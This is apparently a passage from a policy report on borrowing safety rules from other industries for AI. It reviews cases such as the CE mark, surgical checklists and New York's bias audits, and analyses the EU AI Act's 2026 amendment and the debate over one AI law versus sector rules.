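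Device approval and surgical checklists had the most encouraging results, although their answers differ in every column. Neither has a "no" for harm, evidence, reason to comply or purpose, while each of the other six rows has at least one "no" in those four columns. This may mean that regulators can work around a missing checker or a changing product, but not around the other four problems. The FDA did find a way to handle changing software, and the Norwegian hospitals cut complications without an outside inspector.

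But there are 63 ways to choose one or more of the six columns, and with only eight rows, some choice may well separate the good results from the bad by luck. The pattern would also break if someone scored implants "partly" on harm, which would be fair because toys and implants both injure people physically. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows how each case ended, which makes it easy to find a "no" for a failure.

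### Five patterns and their exceptions

The form of a rule seems to transfer more easily than the institutions behind it. Berkowitz and colleagues note that Russia imported the most sophisticated company law in its region, but violations of shareholders' rights remained systematic. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2013) call this "isomorphic mimicry". A government copies the outward appearance of organisations that work elsewhere, and this hides the fact that its own do not work.

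AI safety cases carry the same risk. Feakins and colleagues point out that the success of safety cases in other industries is a reason to use them for AI only if the techniques behind that success are adopted too. One AI framework they examined goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without an argument connecting the two. That argument is the main thing a safety case adds to a set of test results.

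The aftermath of the Nimrod accident is a counterexample, because Britain adopted a new institution without the new document proposed alongside it. It took 14 deaths and a long inquiry for Britain to create the Military Aviation Authority, and the Ministry of Defence rejected Haddon-Cave's risk case.

A demand for evidence tends to fail where the new field has no agreed measure, as with fairness in hiring. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) considers clinical research and aviation useful models for AI, but warns that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about a clinical endpoint or an airworthiness standard. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) similarly notes that aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours came from a consensus among experts. Nobody could confirm that an aircraft meets this limit through flying alone, because 95 percent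 confidence would require about 3 billion accident-free hours, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers instead combine the known failure rates of parts.

AI used for emergency response or collision avoidance has no accepted limit on its failure rate and no accident record to derive one from. *Bounding the Black Box* therefore proposes that governments set acceptable failure rates through public deliberation. That would be worth doing, but a limit is of little use until someone can check whether a system meets it.

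The FDA's change plans show that a rule can work without a measure for the whole field, because the agency judges each manufacturer's proposed tests separately. Nor does a good measure guarantee that a rule will work. Ontario's hospitals counted deaths and complications, both accepted measures of surgical safety, and researchers used those counts to find that the checklist made little difference there.

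The PIP case and New York's bias audits both suggest that checkers paid by the company they check need an overseer. The FAA left much of the detailed work on the 737 MAX to Boeing employees, so *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) oversimplifies when it claims that aviation rejects manufacturers' own assurances. This is the paper's first example of independent oversight, which it presents as standard practice in high-risk industries. In *New rules?*, Davies and Smakman (2024) compared British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions, and concluded that private checks can help but cannot replace a regulator with real powers. They also want regulators and independent bodies to lead in designing tests, so that companies can't shape the tests to suit themselves.

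Payment is only part of the problem, however. No oil company paid the government inspectors who found little wrong with the Piper Alpha oil platform shortly before it exploded. If companies stop paying their inspectors, the inspectors have one less reason to be lenient, but they still need the skill and time to find hazards.

People can also obey a rule and miss its purpose. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, with little effect on patients. This can happen even when a rule wasn't borrowed from another sector. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japanese nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance because people overlooked uncomfortable knowledge.

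At one hospital in the first checklist study, by contrast, wound infections fell sharply after staff began giving most patients antibiotics on time. The step that staff ticked off directly protected the patient. Compliance is a much poorer guide to patient safety when the tick stands for something harder to see, such as whether a nurse feels able to contradict a surgeon.

Adapting a borrowed rule after it fails can rescue it. The FAA moved its incident reporting to NASA within a year of finding that pilots would not confide in it. Adaptation worked less well in computer security, where the Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book and ended duplicate evaluations, but evaluations were still slow.

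Whether anyone repairs a failing rule may depend on who can see the failure. Berkowitz and colleagues argue that people who find a law useful have a reason to demand institutions that make it work. Ruptured implants are easier to notice than biased rankings, which may be one reason Europe tightened its medical device rules while New York has kept the same audit law.

### How well the theories fit

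Kahn-Freund identified three reasons lawmakers copy foreign law: to make several countries' laws uniform, to catch up with a social change that both countries share, or to bring about a change at home. He thought the last raised the sharpest problems. The American military hoped the Orange Book would produce a commercial supply of high-security computers, Ontario's hospitals needed the checklist to change how teams worked, and New York's law needed an auditing profession that did not exist. All three had disappointing results. The FDA's change plans, by contrast, responded to software retraining that companies were already doing.

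The CE mark fits Kahn-Freund's account less well. European legislators used it to make national rules uniform, and he expected relatively little trouble with borrowing for that purpose, yet the mark failed to protect women from PIP's breast implants. However, he was considering rules that moved between countries within the same subject, while the CE mark also moved from toys to implants.

His larger claim was that power matters more than culture. He cited England, which took even details of its divorce law from Australia and New Zealand, while neighbouring Ireland kept a constitutional ban on divorce. The Pentagon's guidance on responsible AI is the best evidence for this claim, because new leaders disowned much of the thinking behind it.

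Teubner predicted that a borrowed rule would take on a new meaning and change the field around it. The four-fifths rule fits the first part, since a rule of thumb for investigators became a definition of discrimination in software. European device law fits both parts, because the audits became stricter and most of the old notified bodies were not authorised when the new regime began. But the prediction is hard to disprove because it doesn't specify what the changes will be. Ontario comes closest to a counterexample, as the mandate there seems to have altered little except the forms.

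The transplant effect fits the contrast between Norway and Ontario, but it does not explain the Pentagon's reversal, because the guidance there was both adapted and familiar.

None of the three theories explains why the bank rules suited generative AI so badly. Kahn-Freund can help explain the wider loosening of bank supervision, but the poor fit arose in the same banks, under the same regulators. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes a similar case in genetic engineering. In the 1970s scientists called for a pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different sources, and researchers widely observed it while they agreed on safety rules. Scientists later called for a pause on editing human embryos, but in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the birth of babies from edited embryos. The field and the method of control were the same, but the newer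 technology involved more people, more money and ethical disagreements that were harder to settle than the earlier questions about laboratory safety.

### Other explanations for the failures

Some rules were already weak in the sectors they came from. The military found the Orange Book's secrecy model awkward too, and financial auditors often lack enough evidence for their opinions. Davies and Smakman found that monitoring after sale had worked poorly in some of the British sectors that people hold up as models for AI. Weakness in the original sector explains much of the Orange Book's failure, but it doesn't explain why the CE mark or the checklist failed, because those methods suited toys and cockpits well.

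A lack of money explains part of what happened in New York, where the city's helpline failed most of the Comptroller's test callers, and on the Nimrod, where the ministry was cutting costs. New York's enforcement department now has more staff and money under the same audit law, so the effect of funding may soon be clearer. If many more employers publish audits, a lack of money was probably the main obstacle, but if officials still can't tell which employers have to comply, the main obstacle was probably the law's definition. A lack of money is a poor explanation for why TÜV Rheinland, a large company that received fees for its work, never tested a PIP implant.

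Industry may also have weakened a rule while lawmakers were writing it, as a critic said of New York's law. This is consistent with Kahn-Freund's theory, in which organised interests are central. The original rule may also be a compromise between parties other than those the copied rule will affect. According to RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, countries adopted the controls on the spread of nuclear weapons that they would accept, not the most foolproof ones. Davies and Smakman add that governments sometimes also require regulators to promote innovation or competitiveness. They think the experience of other sectors suggests that this can compromise safety without much benefit to the public.

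It is also possible that any new rule would have struggled. Pritchett and colleagues call placing unrealistic demands on young institutions "premature load bearing", which undermines the learning and political support they need. Europe asked its notified bodies to qualify again and recertify thousands of devices at about the same time, and many Ontario hospitals had to introduce the checklist at once. Davies and Smakman are more hopeful. They think a government can set up an AI regulator early and improve it as evidence arrives, because British regulators developed gradually in response to harm. The two views are compatible if the regulator's first duties are small enough for its staff to carry out.

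To distinguish this last explanation from the transplant theories, a researcher would have to compare a borrowed rule with a home-grown one in the same field at the same time. None of the eight cases allows this. The Norwegian trial, the best experiment among them, compared the checklist with no checklist rather than with one that surgeons had devised themselves.

### Why the cases cannot give a failure rate

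Governments hold inquiries into crashes and scandals, but seldom into rules that work. Suppose lawmakers borrow 100 rules, of which 80 work and 20 fail. If researchers or investigators examine half the failures and one in twenty successes, the published record will contain ten failures and four successes. Someone who relied on that record would put the failure rate at 71 percent instead of 20 percent.

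People also stop noticing that successful rules were borrowed. Individual logins and audit records spread through business computing partly because of the Orange Book, but few people who log in at work think of them as military rules. Failures can be overlooked too, because undetected harm, such as hidden discrimination, may never prompt an inquiry.

Eight rules are too few to estimate precisely how often borrowed rules fail. If five of eight randomly chosen rules failed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from about a quarter to about nine-tenths. These eight are also not a random sample, because people chose to document them for their lessons.

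*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found researchers raising similar concerns: history does not directly show what would have happened otherwise, a crucial event may have occurred only once, and the surviving records may be biased. A few cases can still refute a claim that something always or never happens. The Norwegian trial, for instance, disproves the claim that aviation safety methods cannot work in hospitals. Cases can also show how a rule fails, so that regulators can look for the same failure elsewhere.

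### Scholarship on industry analogies

Kierans and colleagues divide writers on liability for AI into three groups. The first would apply the control systems of high-risk industries to frontier AI with only minor changes. The second tests particular tools. One study that Kierans and colleagues cite found that methods for finding hazards in aircraft and medical devices also reveal hazards in machine learning, but need continuous monitoring after release. The third group, which includes Kierans and colleagues, chooses methods from different industries according to the type of harm. The eight cases are evidence against the first group's view, because even rules that had worked well in their original sectors needed more than minor changes.

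Vermeer likewise finds no perfect model among nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He argues that the best model depends on the type of AI. Controls like those on nuclear technology may suit AI that could cause broad harm, takes large resources to build and relies on equipment that governments can monitor. Low-risk AI could follow the internet's lighter approach. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, he suggests genetic engineering as the model. He warns against copying the controls on encryption, because export limits did not stop the knowledge from spreading.

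This is more useful than looking for one best analogy, but a single model can change categories. Training it may take a huge data centre, which inspectors could find, while a copy of the finished model may run on much smaller machines. Ansari describes a similar problem with proposals that cloud companies should check their customers' identities, as banks do. Such checks are fairly practical when a few large customers rent computers for long training runs, but harder when software sends a finished model vast numbers of small requests.

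Hatz defends analogies even between very different fields. Many of the works in her review reject copying the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, but they still use nuclear history to describe strategic problems, to learn what to avoid and to widen the range of proposals that people take seriously. Learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. Similarly, Watson wrote in the later chapter *Legal Transplants* that the French civil code's law on wrongful harm owed much to Roman rules that its drafters did not accept. This is a good defence of analogy as a way of thinking, but it gives less support to binding rules, because a company that has to comply needs evidence it can produce and an inspector who can judge it.

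*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) proposes borrowing only part of aviation's system. Under aviation's software standard, every requirement must be traceable to code and a test, and all code must be traceable to a requirement. Code without a requirement counts as a fault even if it works. According to European aviation studies, this breaks down for machine learning, where the link between requirements and behaviour is statistical. Zietsman would therefore apply the principle to the written instructions and policies that govern an AI system, since these stay the same until someone edits them.

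One part of this proposal looks especially useful for AI that changes often. If an approved aviation software tool moves to a new setting, the applicant must show that the new setting is equivalent or qualify the tool again. A similar rule could require an AI company to show after each change of setting that its old safety checks still apply. The rest is weaker. Zietsman is promoting a scoring system for such documents, and a complete set of instructions does not ensure that a model follows them, just as PIP's design file specified the right gel but did not ensure that the company used it.

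## One AI law for all sectors or separate rules for each

A horizontal AI law transplants legal rules into many sectors at once. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, took its procedures from product safety and applied them to hiring, schools, border control and lending. Legislators can also borrow in the other direction, by copying duties written for AI in general into the existing rules for machines or medical devices. In 2026 the EU removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, and in December of that year it was still deciding whether to do the same for medical devices.

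### How the AI Act divides the work

The Act has two lists of high-risk systems. One, Annex III, covers uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Most of these uses had no safety law of their own, so the Act is their main safety law.

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU laws on products that had safety rules long before the Act. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a part of one that people's safety depends on, and the product's own law requires an outside assessment. For products in Section A of the annex, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, the AI Act's duties apply directly, on top of the product law. For products in Section B, such as cars, trains and aircraft, almost none of these duties apply directly. Instead,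 the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under the sector's own law.

| AI system | Place in the AI Act | Law that sets the duties | Start of the main AI duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that scores job applicants | Annex III | AI Act | December 2027 |
| Bank's loan-scoring model | Annex III | AI Act, partly through financial law | December 2027 |
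| Program that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays | Annex I, Section A | AI Act and medical device law | August 2028 |
| Collision detector on a forklift | Annex I, Section B since July 2026 | Machinery law | August 2028 |
| General-purpose model | A chapter of its own | AI Act | August 2025 |

The EU AI Act treats banks differently because they already have detailed rules and their own supervisors. A bank that builds a loan-scoring model can meet most of the Act's quality management requirements by following the governance rules in EU financial law. It must still manage the model's risks and report serious incidents under the Act, but its financial supervisor normally enforces these duties.

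General-purpose models do not belong to any one sector, since the same model may draft lesson plans and answer a bank's customers. The European Commission's AI Office supervises their developers directly.

### The 2026 amendment

In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment to the AI Act called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards were not ready and governments were late in setting up enforcement authorities. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators separated the proposal from a wider package on data and privacy so that it would take effect before 2 August. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026.

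The EU's institutions disagreed about how far each sector should have its own AI rules. According to the manufacturers' association MedTech Europe, the Commission wanted the AI Act to keep applying directly to products such as medical devices. Parliament wanted a much bigger change, and its position of 26 March, summarised in IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, would have removed Section A and moved its laws to Section B. The Council, which represents the member countries' governments, wanted to keep both sets of duties for devices, and the final compromise largely followed its position. Parliament approved the compromise on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

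The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps eleven product laws in Section A and moves only machinery. The Commission must write AI requirements into the machinery law through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that Parliament or the Council can block. These rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as training data, logs, human oversight and incident reports, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, says the aim is to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, but adds that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

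The Commission can use delegated acts to lift individual AI Act duties for products that remain in Section A, but only where the product's own law already protects people at least as well and overall protection does not fall. The deadline for these acts is 2 August 2027. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* points out that device makers must satisfy both laws until the Commission adopts them.

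Device law, for example, already requires the lung program's manufacturer to manage risks throughout the product's life, so the Commission could probably lift much of the AI Act's separate duty to do so. But the AI Act also requires training and test data to suit the setting where people will use the system. That duty addresses cases such as a program tested on crash victims and then sold to a hospital that mostly sees small lung collapses. Device law demands clinical evidence but has no equally specific rule about data, so there is a good case for keeping this duty.

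The two sections differ most in what happens if the Commission is late. Device makers will have to meet some overlapping duties if it fails to adopt limits for Section A. If it fails to write the AI requirements for machinery, there will be none for forklifts and factory robots, because the AI Act's own requirements no longer apply to them directly.

The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Systems already on the market by those dates don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly. A company that sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting the duties. Providers of tools meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The exemption for existing systems gives companies a reason to leave an old program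 unchanged, including its faults, much as device makers froze their software before seeking FDA clearance.

Under the amended Act, software that only makes a lift run more efficiently no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. Companies now have to help their staff learn about AI but no longer have to ensure that they know enough. From 2 December 2026, the Act also bans AI systems for making sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent.

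The AI Office gained power over many AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For example, it supervises a hiring tool sold by the model's developer, while a national authority usually supervises an identical tool that another company builds on the same model. Exceptions to the AI Office's power include products under Annex I, critical infrastructure, the courts, and systems that banks provide, because legislators thought specialist supervisors should stay in charge of these.

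Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only bought itself time. Raposo also objects more broadly that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Calling the changes cosmetic is fair for hiring tools, which face nearly the same duties sixteen months later, but less fair for machinery, where the amendment changed which law sets the duties.

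### The argument over machines and medical devices

Less than a month after proposing an amendment that kept medical devices under the AI Act, the Commission proposed taking them out through a reform of medical device law. The reform, published on 16 December 2025, would move devices from Section A to Section B (E-HEALTH-COM, 2026). Conformity assessment would then follow device law entirely, and the AI Act's requirements would apply to devices only through later rules.

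Parliament's health committee voted on 3 December 2026 for a version of the reform that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Council adopted its own position on 8 December. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text. If devices move to Section B, the Commission may spend part of 2027 deciding which AI Act duties to lift for products that are about to leave the Act's direct scope anyway.

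Manufacturers want the move. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Its maker already has to prove that the software works on patients and monitor it after sale, so the association argues that a separate procedure for the AI would repeat this work without making anyone safer. It also argues that the risk from an AI glucose monitor can't be separated from the device. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that experts on a panel at a conference in Barcelona also called for a simpler framework for AI in healthcare products.

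The point about inseparable risks is good because nobody can judge a glucose reading without knowing how patients will use it. The complaint about a separate procedure is weaker because, under Section A, a manufacturer follows the procedure in device law, and the same assessment covers the AI Act's requirements. The manufacturer has more requirements to meet but doesn't need a second approval.

A bottleneck could still develop, as it did under the stricter device rules of 2021, because the notified bodies that assess devices also have to qualify under the AI Act. The 2026 amendment is meant to prevent this by letting qualified device bodies assess AI while they wait to qualify under the Act, and by offering a single application for both laws. These bodies must apply by 28 January 2028.

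Patient advocates and testing bodies oppose the move. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected to Parliament's similar plan in March, warning that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful duties attached to it. The group did not think that copying the AI Act's requirements into device law would close the gap. Its warning is accurate until the new rules exist, and after that its accuracy depends on how fully the Commission copies the requirements.

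The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, said after the committee vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its *Medizinprodukte* makes a similar criticism of the Council's position. The association proposed reducing checks and costs only for manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety. Its members earn money from inspections, so they benefit from stricter rules. The proposal shares a weakness with the FDA's Pre-Cert pilot, since a company's good record doesn't show that its next product is safe.

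In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), two leaders of the European Trade Union Confederation oppose moving machinery from the general AI law to separate rules. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They fear that machines will lack safeguards such as record-keeping until 2028, and argue that technical standards cannot fill the gap because a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't require.

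Ståhl and Romani are right about standards, but the move to Section B did not cause the gap before 2028, because the AI Act's duties for machines had not started and the amendment postponed the same duties for lifts and medical devices to August 2028. The new machinery law, which takes effect in January 2027, will also provide some protection in the meantime because it covers software and autonomous systems. The greater danger is that the Commission misses its deadline or writes weaker rules. Ståhl and Romani add that the move followed sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry, so the same companies may try to influence the new rules.

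### Britain and the United States

The UK chose to rely on its existing regulators. In a 2023 paper, the government gave them five shared principles, including safety, fairness and a way to challenge decisions, and asked them to apply these under the laws they already enforced. The medicines and devices regulator would deal with the lung program, and the financial regulators with the loan model.

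The hiring tool has no obvious sector regulator in Britain, so some of the oversight has come from the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in every industry. In 2024 it published the results of audits of AI recruitment tools, which the developers had agreed to, and made almost 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates by protected characteristics, and others guessed people's gender or ethnicity from their names. Britain relied on a cross-sector regulator to find these problems even though it has no cross-sector AI law.

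The EU's machinery decision may also bring some of its AI rules into part of the UK. According to the UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's memorandum *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), EU machinery law applies in Northern Ireland under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement on trade there. AI requirements added to that law should therefore normally apply to machines sold in Northern Ireland.

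The United States has no general federal AI law. The FDA reviews medical devices, while the bank regulators have excluded generative AI from their model guidance. States and cities have added rules, such as California's for frontier developers and New York City's for hiring tools. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 on AI in areas such as employment, lending and health care, then postponed it in 2025. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws.

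This mixture can leave out important systems. Many American hospitals develop AI for their own patients, and a program that a hospital never sells fits poorly into rules for commercial devices. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a specific framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use. It would regulate these systems, but not as commercial devices. Filling the gap with an even narrower rule makes sense if hospitals can test their own programs well, but Congress would have to keep adding rules as new gaps appeared.

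### Arguments for one law

Supporters of a single AI law for all sectors argue that it covers uses no sector regulator oversees. Hiring is the clearest example. New York City passed a separate law for hiring tools, but its enforcement department could not tell which employers had to comply. The EU's AI Act avoids part of that problem because its duties fall mainly on the company that sells the tool, regardless of how much weight an employer gives the tool's score. But that company will usually assess its own compliance, so job applicants in the EU may not be much better protected until an authority starts testing the tools.

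A single AI law for all sectors also has gaps, because legislators have to decide which uses count as high-risk. The EU AI Act's list includes loan scoring but not payments, so the high-risk duties normally wouldn't apply to a bank's payments agent, even though it could lose customers' money. Only banking and consumer law would protect those customers. The Act also excludes systems used only by the military.

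A second argument for a single law is consistency. If each regulator requires its own form of technical documentation, a company selling the same program to hospitals and banks has to document it separately for each. People should also have similar protection wherever AI affects them. But the cases suggest that common wording produces less consistency than its supporters hope. German and French courts disagreed about TÜV Rheinland under the same directive, and the surgical checklist worked better in Norway, where hospitals adapted it, than in Ontario, where most used one version.

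General-purpose models provide a much better argument for common rules. A bank usually cannot inspect a model it buys, and the FDA can only invite the model's developer to submit a confidential file. Neither can see how the same model is failing in other industries. A regulator with power over the developer could demand the information once and share it with both.

EU law requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk AI system to agree in writing with the system's maker on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. The 2026 amendment added fines for breaking this rule. The threat of a fine should help slightly, because a small hospital software company has little power to demand such terms from a large AI developer on its own.

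### Arguments for separate rules

The best argument for separate rules for each sector is that the inspectors who enforce them understand the hazard. Offshore inspectors could question an oil company's account of where gas would go, and the FDA could rework its approval process for software that changes. An inspector who has spent years on hiring discrimination would be poorly equipped to do either.

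But specialist knowledge doesn't guarantee independence. The Department of Energy promoted oil production while also inspecting platforms, and the Ministry of Defence approved the safety case for its own Nimrod aircraft. A regulator that deals with one industry every day may come to share its views. An authority that covers every industry depends less on any one of them, although the largest AI companies could still influence it.

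Sector regulators can also fit a rule to its setting. The machinery plan looks promising by the two tests that Berkowitz and colleagues used for imported law, because the Commission can adapt the AI requirements to machines and manufacturers already know the CE procedure. But the purpose of adapting matters. The FDA adapted its rules so that manufacturers could update software safely, whereas the machinery industry asked for changes to reduce its compliance work. The two goals can be compatible, but an outsider could tell whether they are only by comparing the new machinery rules with the AI Act line by line.

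Avoiding duplicate rules is also a reasonable goal, but it applies to fewer systems than people in the debate suggest. A cancer detection program must follow two sets of rules, while the AI Act is the only product safety law that covers a hiring tool. Moving hiring tools to sector law would leave them covered only by the discrimination and data protection laws that predate the Act.

### Which duties could be common

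The choice does not have to be between one complete law and a dozen separate ones. Legislators could divide each duty into a common part and a part that depends on the sector:

| Duty | Common to all sectors | Supplied by the sector |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Log the inputs, the outputs and the software version | What else to record, and for how long |
| Testing | Publish separate results for relevant groups and settings | Which errors matter, and how many are acceptable |
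| Human oversight | Give someone the authority to reject an output | How much time that person has, and whether stopping is safe |
| Updates | Warn customers before changing a model | Which changes need a new approval |
| Incidents | Use one reporting form and protect people who report | Investigators who know the field |
| Outside checks | Limit checkers' financial ties to the company | The skills needed to find the hazard |

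Human oversight shows why the second column isn't enough. Suppose the forklift is moving at 3 metres per second when someone steps out 4 metres ahead. If it slows by 3 metres per second each second, it needs

3² / (2 × 3) = 1.5 metres

to stop. That leaves 2.5 metres, or about 0.8 seconds, before the brakes must engage. A driver typically takes about a second to react and would hit the person. A detector that reacts in 0.2 seconds would stop the forklift with almost 2 metres to spare.

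A duty to let the driver reject the AI's decision would achieve very little in that time. The detector's miss rate matters much more, but someone has to balance it against false alarms. A more sensitive detector misses fewer people but stops more often for shadows, and a sudden stop can throw a heavy load off the forks, a danger machinery inspectors know well. A recruiter using a hiring tool has days to reconsider a score, so requiring a person to review it is practical.

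Records are easier to share across sectors. Ståhl and Romani's forklift driver needs to know what the sensors detected and which software version was running, and an investigator looking into a wrong payment or a missed lung collapse would start with much the same information. A common format would help investigators see that failures in different industries came from the same model. They would still need experts in each field to explain why each failure mattered.

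A mixed system must also specify what applies when a sector has not finished its own rules. The EU's approach to Section A is safer than its approach to machinery, because the common duties apply until the Commission finds that a sector's own law is at least as good. This leaves companies with some duplicate work but gives them a reason to help finish the sector rules. Under the machinery approach, a manufacturer that dislikes the AI requirements benefits if they are delayed.

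Regulators would also have to share their work quickly. Suppose the Spanish authority suspects that a hiring tool, sold by the developer of its underlying AI model, discriminates against older applicants. Before the 2026 amendment, the authority could have restricted the tool in Spain once the high-risk duties applied. Now it must ask the AI Office to act against the developer, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The Spanish authority can still supervise employers that use the tool, but only one by one. A shorter deadline for urgent cases would help, since a popular hiring tool could reject thousands of people in four months.
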